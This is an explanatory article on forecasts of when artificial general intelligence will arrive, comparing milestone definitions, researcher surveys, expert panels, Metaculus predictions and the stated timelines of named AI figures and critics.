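# When will artificial general intelligence arrive? Optimistic forecasts, the case for a sudden breakthrough, and the argument that physics does not forbid it

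## What is being forecast, and three claims that are often confused

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match or exceed skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes how building AGI went from far-fetched speculation to a concrete goal for many of the largest AI organizations in about a decade. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which people in the field call timelines, range from next year to the next century.

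Two forecasts from 2026 show how wide the disagreement is. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. Half a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI. Those experts sit on a standing panel, which had 339 members from industry, academia and policy when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues first described it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

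Part of that 23-year gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI is improving. But the two groups were also forecasting different machines under different assumptions, and the panel's date applies only if AGI arrives at all.

### A family of targets

There is no agreed test for AGI. RAND Europe (2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds humans at "most economically useful cognitive work". Other definitions require the mental range of a well-educated adult, the ability to pursue goals without human direction, the ability to do original science, or an effect on the economy as large as the Industrial Revolution's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the forecasting literature from the research organization RAND, concludes that AGI is "a family of related concepts". A system could meet one definition but not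 another, for instance by excelling at paid office work while pursuing no goals of its own.

Some forecasters have mostly dropped the term "AGI". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts narrower milestones, such as the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), and uses "AGI" only to refer loosely to them as a group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, used two others, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor. These milestones differ in what AI must be able to do and at what cost.

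| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | Physical work? | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR (AI Futures Project) | Choose and interpret experiments as well as a research staff made up entirely of people as good as the company's best; also do all the coding | No | 1% of the company's computing for research, 5% for coding |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare | No | Any tenth of those jobs on half of the country's AI computing |
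| AGI as the expert panel forecast it (Forecasting Research Institute) | In every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks; be on sale | No | Five times the cost of the human labor |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Do every task better than human workers, without help | Yes, read literally | Cheaper than the worker |
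| Full automation of labor (Grace and colleagues) | For every occupation, machines could be built that do it better | Yes | Cheaper than the worker |

An AI system running in one company's data centers might pick better experiments than the company's best scientist and write all the code to run them, but misread engineering drawings and lose track of a client's case after a few weeks. If the company would rather keep this system than a team of the best human researchers working without AI, the system is a SAR. It is probably not TED-AI, because a good deal of remote work involves reading drawings or handling clients' cases.

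Suppose the next version fixes those faults. It then counts as TED-AI, even if the company never lets an outsider use it. It does not yet count as AGI in the panel's sense, which covers only commercially available systems, but it may once the company sells access at an acceptable price.

HLMI is still some way off, because this system cannot wire a house. Installing the electrical wiring in a new home was one of the sample tasks in the survey by Grace and colleagues. For HLMI, machines would have to do that and every other task for less than a human worker costs. Full automation of labor requires almost the same thing, but for occupations instead of tasks, and no single machine has to both drive the truck and perform the surgery. Both survey milestones leave out work that requires the worker to be human, such as serving on a jury.

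As of 2026, AI has not reached even the SAR stage of this story. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, a project of the research group Epoch AI.

Small changes in wording can shift a forecast by decades. The survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of labor only by 2116. The two look like nearly the same event because, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, occupations are just bundles of tasks.

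Even a single publication can be inconsistent about what it is forecasting. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute post describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance", which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile in the definition the panel received. Lifland and colleagues paraphrase TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work, but the threshold in the model behind their forecasts is 95% of remote jobs.

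The RAND guide needs the same care. Language models did most of its drafting, under human direction and checking, and it is more useful as an overview of the literature than as a source of figures. It describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, whereas the question Grace and colleagues put to researchers included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Its list of definitions also includes the wording of HLMI from an older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which requires machines only to carry out most professions as well as a typical person, a much easier target than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

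### Existing, deployed, felt

In their guide, Sarma and colleagues usefully separate three events that forecasters tend to confuse. First, a capability comes into existence, most likely inside the company that developed it, where outsiders may have no way to confirm it. Next, people deploy it by building it into widely used products and workflows. Finally, its effects become measurable in productivity, employment, national security or the balance between states.

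Computer scientists usually forecast the first of these and economists the last. So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. That gap is modest by historical standards. Sarma and colleagues cite economic histories of American manufacturing in which the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption.

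It is unclear whether AI will take as long. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, whereas a company can offer a new model to customers everywhere on the day it is ready. A sufficiently capable system might also help with its own rollout. But law, regulation or strategy could keep a finished system inside the company that made it. Which stage matters depends on who is asking. A security agency has reason to watch for the first stage, because a dangerous capability can do harm before anyone sells it, while a labor ministry has more time and can watch employment figures.

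SAR and TED-AI are first-stage milestones. HLMI and full automation of labor are too if respondents read the wording literally, but some may not have. One explanation Grace and colleagues offer for the 69-year gap between their two dates is that people took "full automation of labor" to mean that employers had adopted the machines. The panel's version of AGI extends slightly into the second stage because the system must be on the market.

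### Reading a forecast

A timeline is best understood as a probability for each date, spread over many years. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, and the spread around it is often very wide. Eli Lifland's personal forecast for the full automation of coding, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, had a 10% chance by mid-2027, a median in mid-2032, and a 90% chance by 2085. Because the median alone leaves out this spread, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises giving two points instead of one. It summarizes the researcher survey as a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

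In lopsided forecasts like Lifland's, the median also differs from the mode, the single most likely year. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still believe AGI will probably come after 2030. Readers encountered this difference in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), who later added a note to the page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

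A group's "median" forecast can mean two things. The panel's 2050 is the middle expert's answer. For the researcher survey's 2047, Grace and colleagues took three pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each set of three, and averaged all the curves. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2047, which does not mean that half the researchers expect HLMI before then.

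Many forecasts are also conditional, meaning that they hold only if something else is true. The panel's is a good example. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Only then did it ask for the year, supposing that this happens, and the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To turn these into plain probabilities, one multiplies:

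P(by a given year) = P(at all before 2100) × P(by that year, if at all before 2100)

This gives 20% for 2039, 40% (0.8 × 0.5) for 2050 and 60% for 2065. An expert with these answers would not think AGI more likely than not until some year between 2050 and 2065, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the finding. The calculation is rough, because the median answers to two separate questions need not come from the same person. The event being forecast could also come later than AGI, since the panelists might take years to agree about a system that already exists.

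The 2027 forecast has a different kind of condition, about what happens in the world. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and on that assumption they also give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Three months earlier, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group, acknowledged that the group's forecasts had been unclear on this point and said that from then on they would describe what happens if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government halted AI development in early 2027, that would therefore not prove these forecasts wrong. The survey's HLMI question had a milder condition, that human science continues without major disruption.

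### Possible, feasible, near

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive involve three claims of very different strength. AGI is physically possible if no law of nature forbids it. It is feasible if people could build it with knowledge, resources and time that they could obtain. It is near if they will build it within a stated period, such as ten years. Each claim requires the one before it but does not follow from it. For example, the laws of physics allow a crewed voyage to another star, but nobody knows how to build the ship, and we cannot infer a launch date from the physics.

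The evidence for the first claim comes from physics, the theory of computation, and above all the human brain, which is a working example of general intelligence made of ordinary matter. None of this evidence depends on a forecast, so a failed forecast does not weaken it. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. He was wrong about the date, and perhaps his method was flawed, but his error does not show that human-level AI is impossible. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, rightly treats "is it possible at all?" as a question to settle before opening a detailed timelines model.

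Feasibility depends on engineering and resources. It depends in large part on compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). It also depends on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute. Forecasters often combine the two into "effective compute", where halving the compute needed through a better method counts the same as doubling the hardware.

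More compute helps only if the approach is sound. Today's leading systems are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and then usually go through further training. LLMs are a paradigm, a basic way of building AI that most research refines. If this paradigm can reach AGI, feasibility is largely a matter of chips, energy, data and money. If it lacks something essential, AGI also requires an idea that may not have occurred to anyone yet. Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most of the limitations that critics have proposed but finds two plausible: difficulty learning continuously after training and difficulty learning from little data.

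The word "feasible" can cause confusion because it has a much narrower meaning in surveys. Grace and colleagues told respondents that an individual task is feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could implement it within a year if it chose to. A date for feasibility in that sense is already a claim about how soon a lab could implement the task.

The evidence on whether AGI is near consists of expert opinion, the track record of earlier predictions, and trends in compute, algorithms and measured performance. The idea that one algorithmic advance could bring AGI suddenly also bears on this question. If this is correct, a slow trend is only weak evidence that AGI is far off, because the decisive step might not show up in the trend beforehand. Predicting a date would still require an estimate of how likely the advance is in any given year.

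## What surveys of AI researchers and expert panels found

Since 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts has run the best-known survey asking AI researchers when AGI will arrive. Its most quoted result, a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, comes from answers researchers gave in October 2023. Newer figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month.

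### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI venues, asking almost the same questions in each round. The first two rounds covered two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For the third, the team added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to every author whose address they could find, and offered most of them $50 to take part. They kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions. Grace explains in *FAQ*, a 2025 post about the survey's methods, that it described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

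| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The respondent numbers for 2016 come from the first paper in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The larger pool of respondents does not explain the jump, because authors from the two original conferences gave much the same answers in 2023 as everyone else.

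Forecasts for specific tasks moved far less. Respondents in both 2022 and 2023 estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. On average, the predicted dates moved one year earlier, though for 11 tasks they moved later. Researchers already expected most of these tasks within a decade, so there was less room for change. Even so, the contrast suggests that part of the 13-year shift reflected a change in general mood about AI rather than a detailed reassessment of what it would be able to do next.

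These results are now dated. The 2023 survey's findings look two years newer than they are because the journal version appeared in October 2025. Grace wrote that month that a fourth round had taken place in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them by early December 2026.

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

In all three rounds, respondents put full automation of labor at least 69 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although the two milestones are nearly the same. Differences between the people answering cannot explain the gap, because in 2023 the team assigned the questions at random, with 1,714 people answering about tasks and 774 about occupations.

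Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. They suggest that some respondents may have been thinking of adoption, but they also point to a difference in the instructions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents may have allowed for a war or a collapse when they estimated a date for full automation of labor.

According to AI Impacts, the averaged forecast for full automation reaches 20% only in 2051, by which time the forecast for HLMI has passed 50%. If disruption alone explained this gap, respondents would have had to put the chance of disruption by then at roughly 60%, since 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2. Few AI researchers are likely to think disruption is that probable in the next quarter of a century.

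Grace and colleagues suggest in the preprint of the same survey that respondents might also have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Another result from the survey counts somewhat against this. When asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences (77), and neither group is known for manual labor.

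The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be automated later than most, which brings hard cases to mind. Someone answering the HLMI question could simply imagine a very capable machine and estimate when it might exist. But nobody has run an experiment that would settle this, such as asking about HLMI after the same list of jobs.

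### Other effects of wording and averaging

The form of a question can change the forecast even when the milestone stays the same. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each. They gave the other half fixed periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked for the probability of success within each. The first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34.

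The raw answers show the same inconsistency. According to AI Impacts, the median respondent asked for a date gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent asked for a probability gave it a 30% chance over the same period. The published date of 2047 weights the two groups equally, which is a reasonable compromise, but there is no evidence about which form of the question produces better forecasts.

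The forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalyzed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. He also merged the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast, which reached 50% in 2073. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here, so the 2073 date is best read as a sign of how much the method matters, not as a correction.

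Adamczewski found that many respondents gave full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100 a probability close to zero, while many others gave it a probability close to one. The date at which the averaged forecast passes 50% may therefore represent the views of very few people. Opinion about HLMI is less polarized. He also found that reports of the survey mention the HLMI result far more often than the later date for full automation, so the public has mostly heard the more optimistic of the two findings.

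Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they entered it, then projected that pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly and far below the 93 years for full automation of labor. This gives the earlier date only weak support, because matching humans in one research area is easier than matching them at everything.

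### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's November 2025 post *Introducing LEAP*. The institute also puts the same questions to 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, so called because they predicted accurately in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

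In the eighth round, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the panel's median date is 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the superforecasters the same questions, and they also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Allowing for the 20% chance that this does not happen moves the experts' 50% point later than 2050. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches

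0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%

This is halfway between the experts' 50% for 2050 and their 75% for 2065. If the probability rises steadily between those years, it reaches 62.5% halfway through the period:

2050 + (15 ÷ 2) = 2057.5

So the experts' figures imply a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057, seven years later than the headline suggests.

The result is approximate for two reasons. The smaller is that it assumes a steady rise. The conditional forecast takes 11 years to rise from 25% to 50% and another 15 to reach 75%, so the rise is probably already slowing after 2050, which would put the true crossing point slightly before 2057.

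The larger problem is that 80% and 2050 are the middle answers to separate questions. Some experts who doubt that AGI will come this century may expect it very soon if it comes at all, because they think current methods will either succeed quickly or get stuck for decades. Others may be nearly certain of AGI but expect it in the 2080s. The proper method is to work out each expert's 50% date and take the middle one. The result could be some years before or after 2057. Experts who put the overall probability below 50% would have no such date this century.

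The panel surveys the same experts repeatedly, so it can also track whether their views change. Wave 8 repeated a question from mid-2025 about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 stands for a technology like electricity and level 10 for something like the rise of humans. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months in which AI advanced quickly.

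The Wave 8 figures seem to be the panel's most recent forecast of when AGI will arrive, because later waves turned to other subjects. Wave 9 covered major risks, including global catastrophes and cybercrime, and Wave 10 covered possible benefits such as longer lives and greater wealth, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes.

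### Forecasting what a panel will agree on

There is no accepted test for AGI, so asking whether most panelists will agree that it exists lets a vote decide which forecasters were right. But forecasters are then partly predicting the behavior of the panelists, who might be slow to agree or so impressed by a system that they declare it AGI too early.

Questions of this type are also easy to misreport. One of the first LEAP waves described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute at first reported these figures as the chances experts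 gave each scenario.

A reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* that this was wrong. A scenario can be the closest match without coming true if the other two fit worse. More seriously, a share of the vote is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure of a win. Similarly, a panelist could be certain that 23% of colleagues will choose the rapid scenario and still think it has almost no chance of being the most popular choice.

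The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording in both the post and the full report. The answers are still some evidence of what experts think their colleagues will conclude, but we cannot calculate the probability of rapid progress from them.

The AGI question does not have this flaw, because respondents directly estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. The 80% is a real probability, but of majority agreement rather than of AGI itself.

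Superforecasters are practiced at giving probabilities, but their answers also depend heavily on definitions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament predicted a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. In a follow-up survey, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, ten years later, under a definition that required cheap AI to fully substitute for human labor or bring about a similarly profound change. The same tournament could therefore be cited to show that superforecasters expect AGI fairly soon or that they hardly expect it at all.

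### The AAAI survey

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 researchers, along with a survey of the wider AI community. AAAI (2025) reported that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. People who doubt that AGI is near often cite this figure.

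This question was about a method, not a date. A researcher who thinks AGI requires a new idea might expect that idea in three years or in fifty, so the 76% is compatible with the HLMI date of 2047 and even with a forecast of 2030. The result is relevant to whether today's paradigm is enough, and therefore to whether we can use trends in computing power to predict when AGI will arrive. But AI companies also improve their algorithms and training methods while they scale up, so a researcher can doubt that scale is sufficient without doubting that these companies will succeed.

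The survey's questions about reasoning give some idea of what respondents thought was missing. Of those who answered, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic, as much of AI did before neural networks became dominant. In the AGI question, "current approaches" meant those of 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how the same people would judge the systems of late 2026.

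The survey had 475 respondents. About two thirds worked mainly in academia, 19% were in corporate research, and around a fifth of the total were students. Respondents could choose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose AI with a physical body, such as robots. The 76% may therefore come from considerably fewer than 475 people, and from those with a particular interest in AGI.

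Some press coverage described the finding too narrowly. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, but the question covered all current approaches. The 76% would not include someone who expected language models to fail but another existing method to succeed.

### Who answers

About 85% of the researchers who received the 2023 AI Impacts survey did not complete it. If their views differ from those of the researchers who did, the results are biased. The team checked for this by looking up details about people who had not responded. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, but Grace estimates that they made up only around a tenth of the people contacted, which limits the effect on the results.

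People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, at 84% of the average rate. Grace and colleagues found that those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for their underrepresentation would make the overall forecast slightly earlier, so this bias does not make researchers seem to expect AGI sooner than they do.

A more common worry is that the survey attracts people preoccupied with powerful AI. Only 7.6% of respondents reported having thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines will arrive, so enthusiasts are unlikely to dominate the results. But this also means that most of the forecasts came from people who had given the question limited thought before taking the survey, which takes about 15 minutes.

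Selection can have a much larger effect when people volunteer. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its open online forecasting exercise for 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. LEAP's definition of AGI is less demanding, requiring AI to beat strong professionals at 90% of their non-physical tasks. Yet the volunteers' median was 20 years earlier than the LEAP experts' conditional median, even though the volunteers made their forecasts first. Differences in the questions may explain part of the gap, but the most likely explanation is that such exercises attract people who already expect rapid progress.

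Experts' forecasts seem to differ little by profession. In the first three waves of LEAP, the institute made 408 pairwise comparisons between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. Only 32 of these, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference, and about 5% would do so by chance. The results give little support to the popular view that engineers are optimistic and economists skeptical, although those waves did not include the later question about AGI.

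Most of the disagreement is between individuals. In the reanalysis by AI Impacts, a quarter of researchers gave less than a 1% chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048, while another quarter gave more than 60%. Many researchers do not seem to realize how divided their field is. When Grace and colleagues asked how much respondents disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% answered "Not much" and only 10% answered "A lot".

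Surveys show that many experts take AGI within a few decades seriously but do not agree on a date. They are good evidence of what researchers believe, but not necessarily of when AGI will arrive, because being an expert at building AI doesn't make someone an expert at predicting it. LEAP will eventually test how accurate expert forecasts are, but its record is still short. In Wave 8, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The evaluation group METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

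Averaging many guesses can produce a good estimate if people's errors cancel out. The framing experiments suggest that many of the researchers' errors do not. Two randomly chosen halves of a very large sample gave dates for HLMI that were 17 years apart because they received different versions of the same question. Surveying ten times as many researchers would measure that gap more precisely but would not show which half was closer to the truth.

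## Forecasting platforms and the public forecasts of AI leaders, researchers and critics

Public forecasts come from people who chose to make them, whereas a survey team decides whom to ask. Public forecasters can also revise their predictions whenever news arrives. The forecasts that get most of the attention are the running estimate on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people predict future events, and the dates that well-known figures in AI give in interviews and essays.

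### How Metaculus produces a date

Anyone can sign up to forecast on Metaculus. The site's *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that it is not a prediction market, because forecasters stake no money. They compete for medals, leaderboard places and some cash prizes. For questions about dates, each forecaster combines up to five curves to spread probability over the future. Metaculus publishes the median of all the forecasts, giving recent ones more weight, as the Community Prediction. It hides this figure for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts do not influence the rest.

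Metaculus says in its help pages that individual errors generally balance out, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". The pages also give an example in which the crowd's forecast falls by 20 points although nobody changes their mind. Two people give an event 80% and 60%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. It drops to 60% when a third person joins at 20%, then to 50% when the person at 60% withdraws. The site's main AGI question gained roughly 400 forecasters between early 2025 and late 2026, so newcomers may account for some of the movement in its forecast.

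The Metaculus Community Prediction has a decent but not outstanding record on AI. Three Metaculus staff members analyzed 64 yes-or-no questions about AI whose outcomes were known. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Community Prediction scored 0.207. On questions of all kinds that resolved in 2021 it scored 0.108, although the two sets may differ in difficulty. It did better on AI questions with a number or date as the answer, where its error was roughly half that of a forecaster who treats every possible answer as equally likely. But many of the AI questions were about funding, laws or company strategy, and the staff warned that a good record on those does not guarantee a good forecast for AGI.

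### A Turing test and a toy Ferrari

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question that Barnett (2020) wrote, requires one AI system to do four things:

1. Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose the machine.
2. Control a robot that builds a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions a person could read.
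3. Average at least 90% on a large question-and-answer exam covering many fields.
4. Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

The system must also be "unified", so a developer cannot simply combine four specialist programs. For example, it should be able to report its progress on the model car. The question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote by Barnett and two AI experts.

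The exam used to be harder because it also required at least 75% in every subject. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money market, still includes that requirement. It was gone from the Metaculus page by February 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* saved a copy.

80,000 Hours argues that the definition is both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because it requires robotic skills, which lag behind other AI abilities, so a system that could do any remote job might still not count. It is too loose because it doesn't require working toward a goal for weeks or having an original scientific idea, so a system could meet every requirement and still be useless as an employee.

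The exam and the programming problems are several years old, and neither is very difficult for the leading models of 2026. The date therefore depends mostly on the Turing test and the toy car, and perhaps on whether anyone arranges a convincing demonstration.

| When people forecast | Median date | Approximate distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | around 2070 | 50 years |
| December 2024 | 2031 | 6 years |
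| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 years |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 years |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | 7 years |
| December 2026 | April 2030 | 3 years |

People usually quote the fall from 50 years to six, but the later rows show a reversal. In early 2025 the median on Metaculus was April 4, 2030. It then slipped by three and a half years before returning to April 15, 2030 by December 2026. Either forecasters overreacted to disappointing news in 2025, or they overreacted to good news in 2026, or each move was reasonable at the time and the two happened to cancel.

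The February 2025 forecast also gave AGI a 25% chance by October 10, 2026. The question was still unresolved after that date, which counts only slightly against the forecast because it had given that outcome a 75% chance.

### What named people predict

Individual forecasts vary even more in what they are about.

| Person | Milestone | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, founder of DeepMind | A system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Two to three years from October 2026 | None given |
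| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do | Before 2028 | 65% |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 | None given |
| Ege Erdil, researcher at Google DeepMind | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% |

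澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Hassabis called AGI "very likely" within five years in April 2026, then put it three to five years away in June and two to three years away in October. The June forecast means mid-2029 to mid-2031 and the October forecast means late 2028 to late 2029, so the early end of the range moved by only about eight months, and most of the change was at the late end. This sequence is uncertain, because Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, notes that other outlets reported longer ranges from talks Hassabis gave earlier in the year.

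His standard for AGI is high. He has suggested training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" would not have to develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes an interview in which he gave it a 50% chance by 2028 and placed full AGI, which could do both, three to six years later. In November 2026 he provisionally raised his estimate to 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). If he still expects the same delay, full AGI would arrive in the early 2030s, a few years after Hassabis expects something very similar.

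Patel (2026) publicly shortened his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, he thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason, but his argument depends on comparing mathematics with AI research. Mathematicians value new concepts, and AI has shown little sign of inventing important ones. AI companies mostly want to know which changes make training cheaper or models smarter, and they can test each change. Persistent searching through well-defined problems, which current AI does extremely well, should therefore be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

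Patel also cites evidence from inside the companies. METR spent three months embedded at Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led over 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures are good evidence of acceleration, but weaker evidence that AI will soon choose research directions as well as the best scientists do, because a well-scoped task is one that somebody has already defined.

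Erdil accepts much of this but still expects full automation later. In a discussion hosted by Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil said his main disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was about software. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably speed up AI research so much that many years of progress will happen in one, even with a fixed stock of chips. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is too weak to give it more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

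Erdil's two figures make an oddly front-loaded forecast. If an intelligence explosion would bring full automation, he assigns up to 20 points of probability to the next two years or so and only about 30 to the eleven years after that. He thinks the feedback loop may well start soon, but if it doesn't, automation will depend on slower growth in computing power, data and everything else.

### People who expect something else to set the pace

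In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they don't offer a date for AGI. They argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and institutions change than on what AI can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The claim about effects is compatible with Hassabis's forecast of 2029, because it doesn't address when AGI will exist. The chasm is a more direct challenge to Patel, whose forecast requires skill at checkable work to carry AI research most of the way.

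Other critics doubt that large language models (LLMs) can reach AGI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that predicting text is not enough. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes that machines learn an internal model of how the world works, largely by observing it. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, has said that the industry's focus on LLMs delayed AGI by five to ten years, according to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. Chollet said this in 2024, when by Patel's account AI could barely solve high school math competition problems, so it is a poor guide to his view of late-2026 systems.

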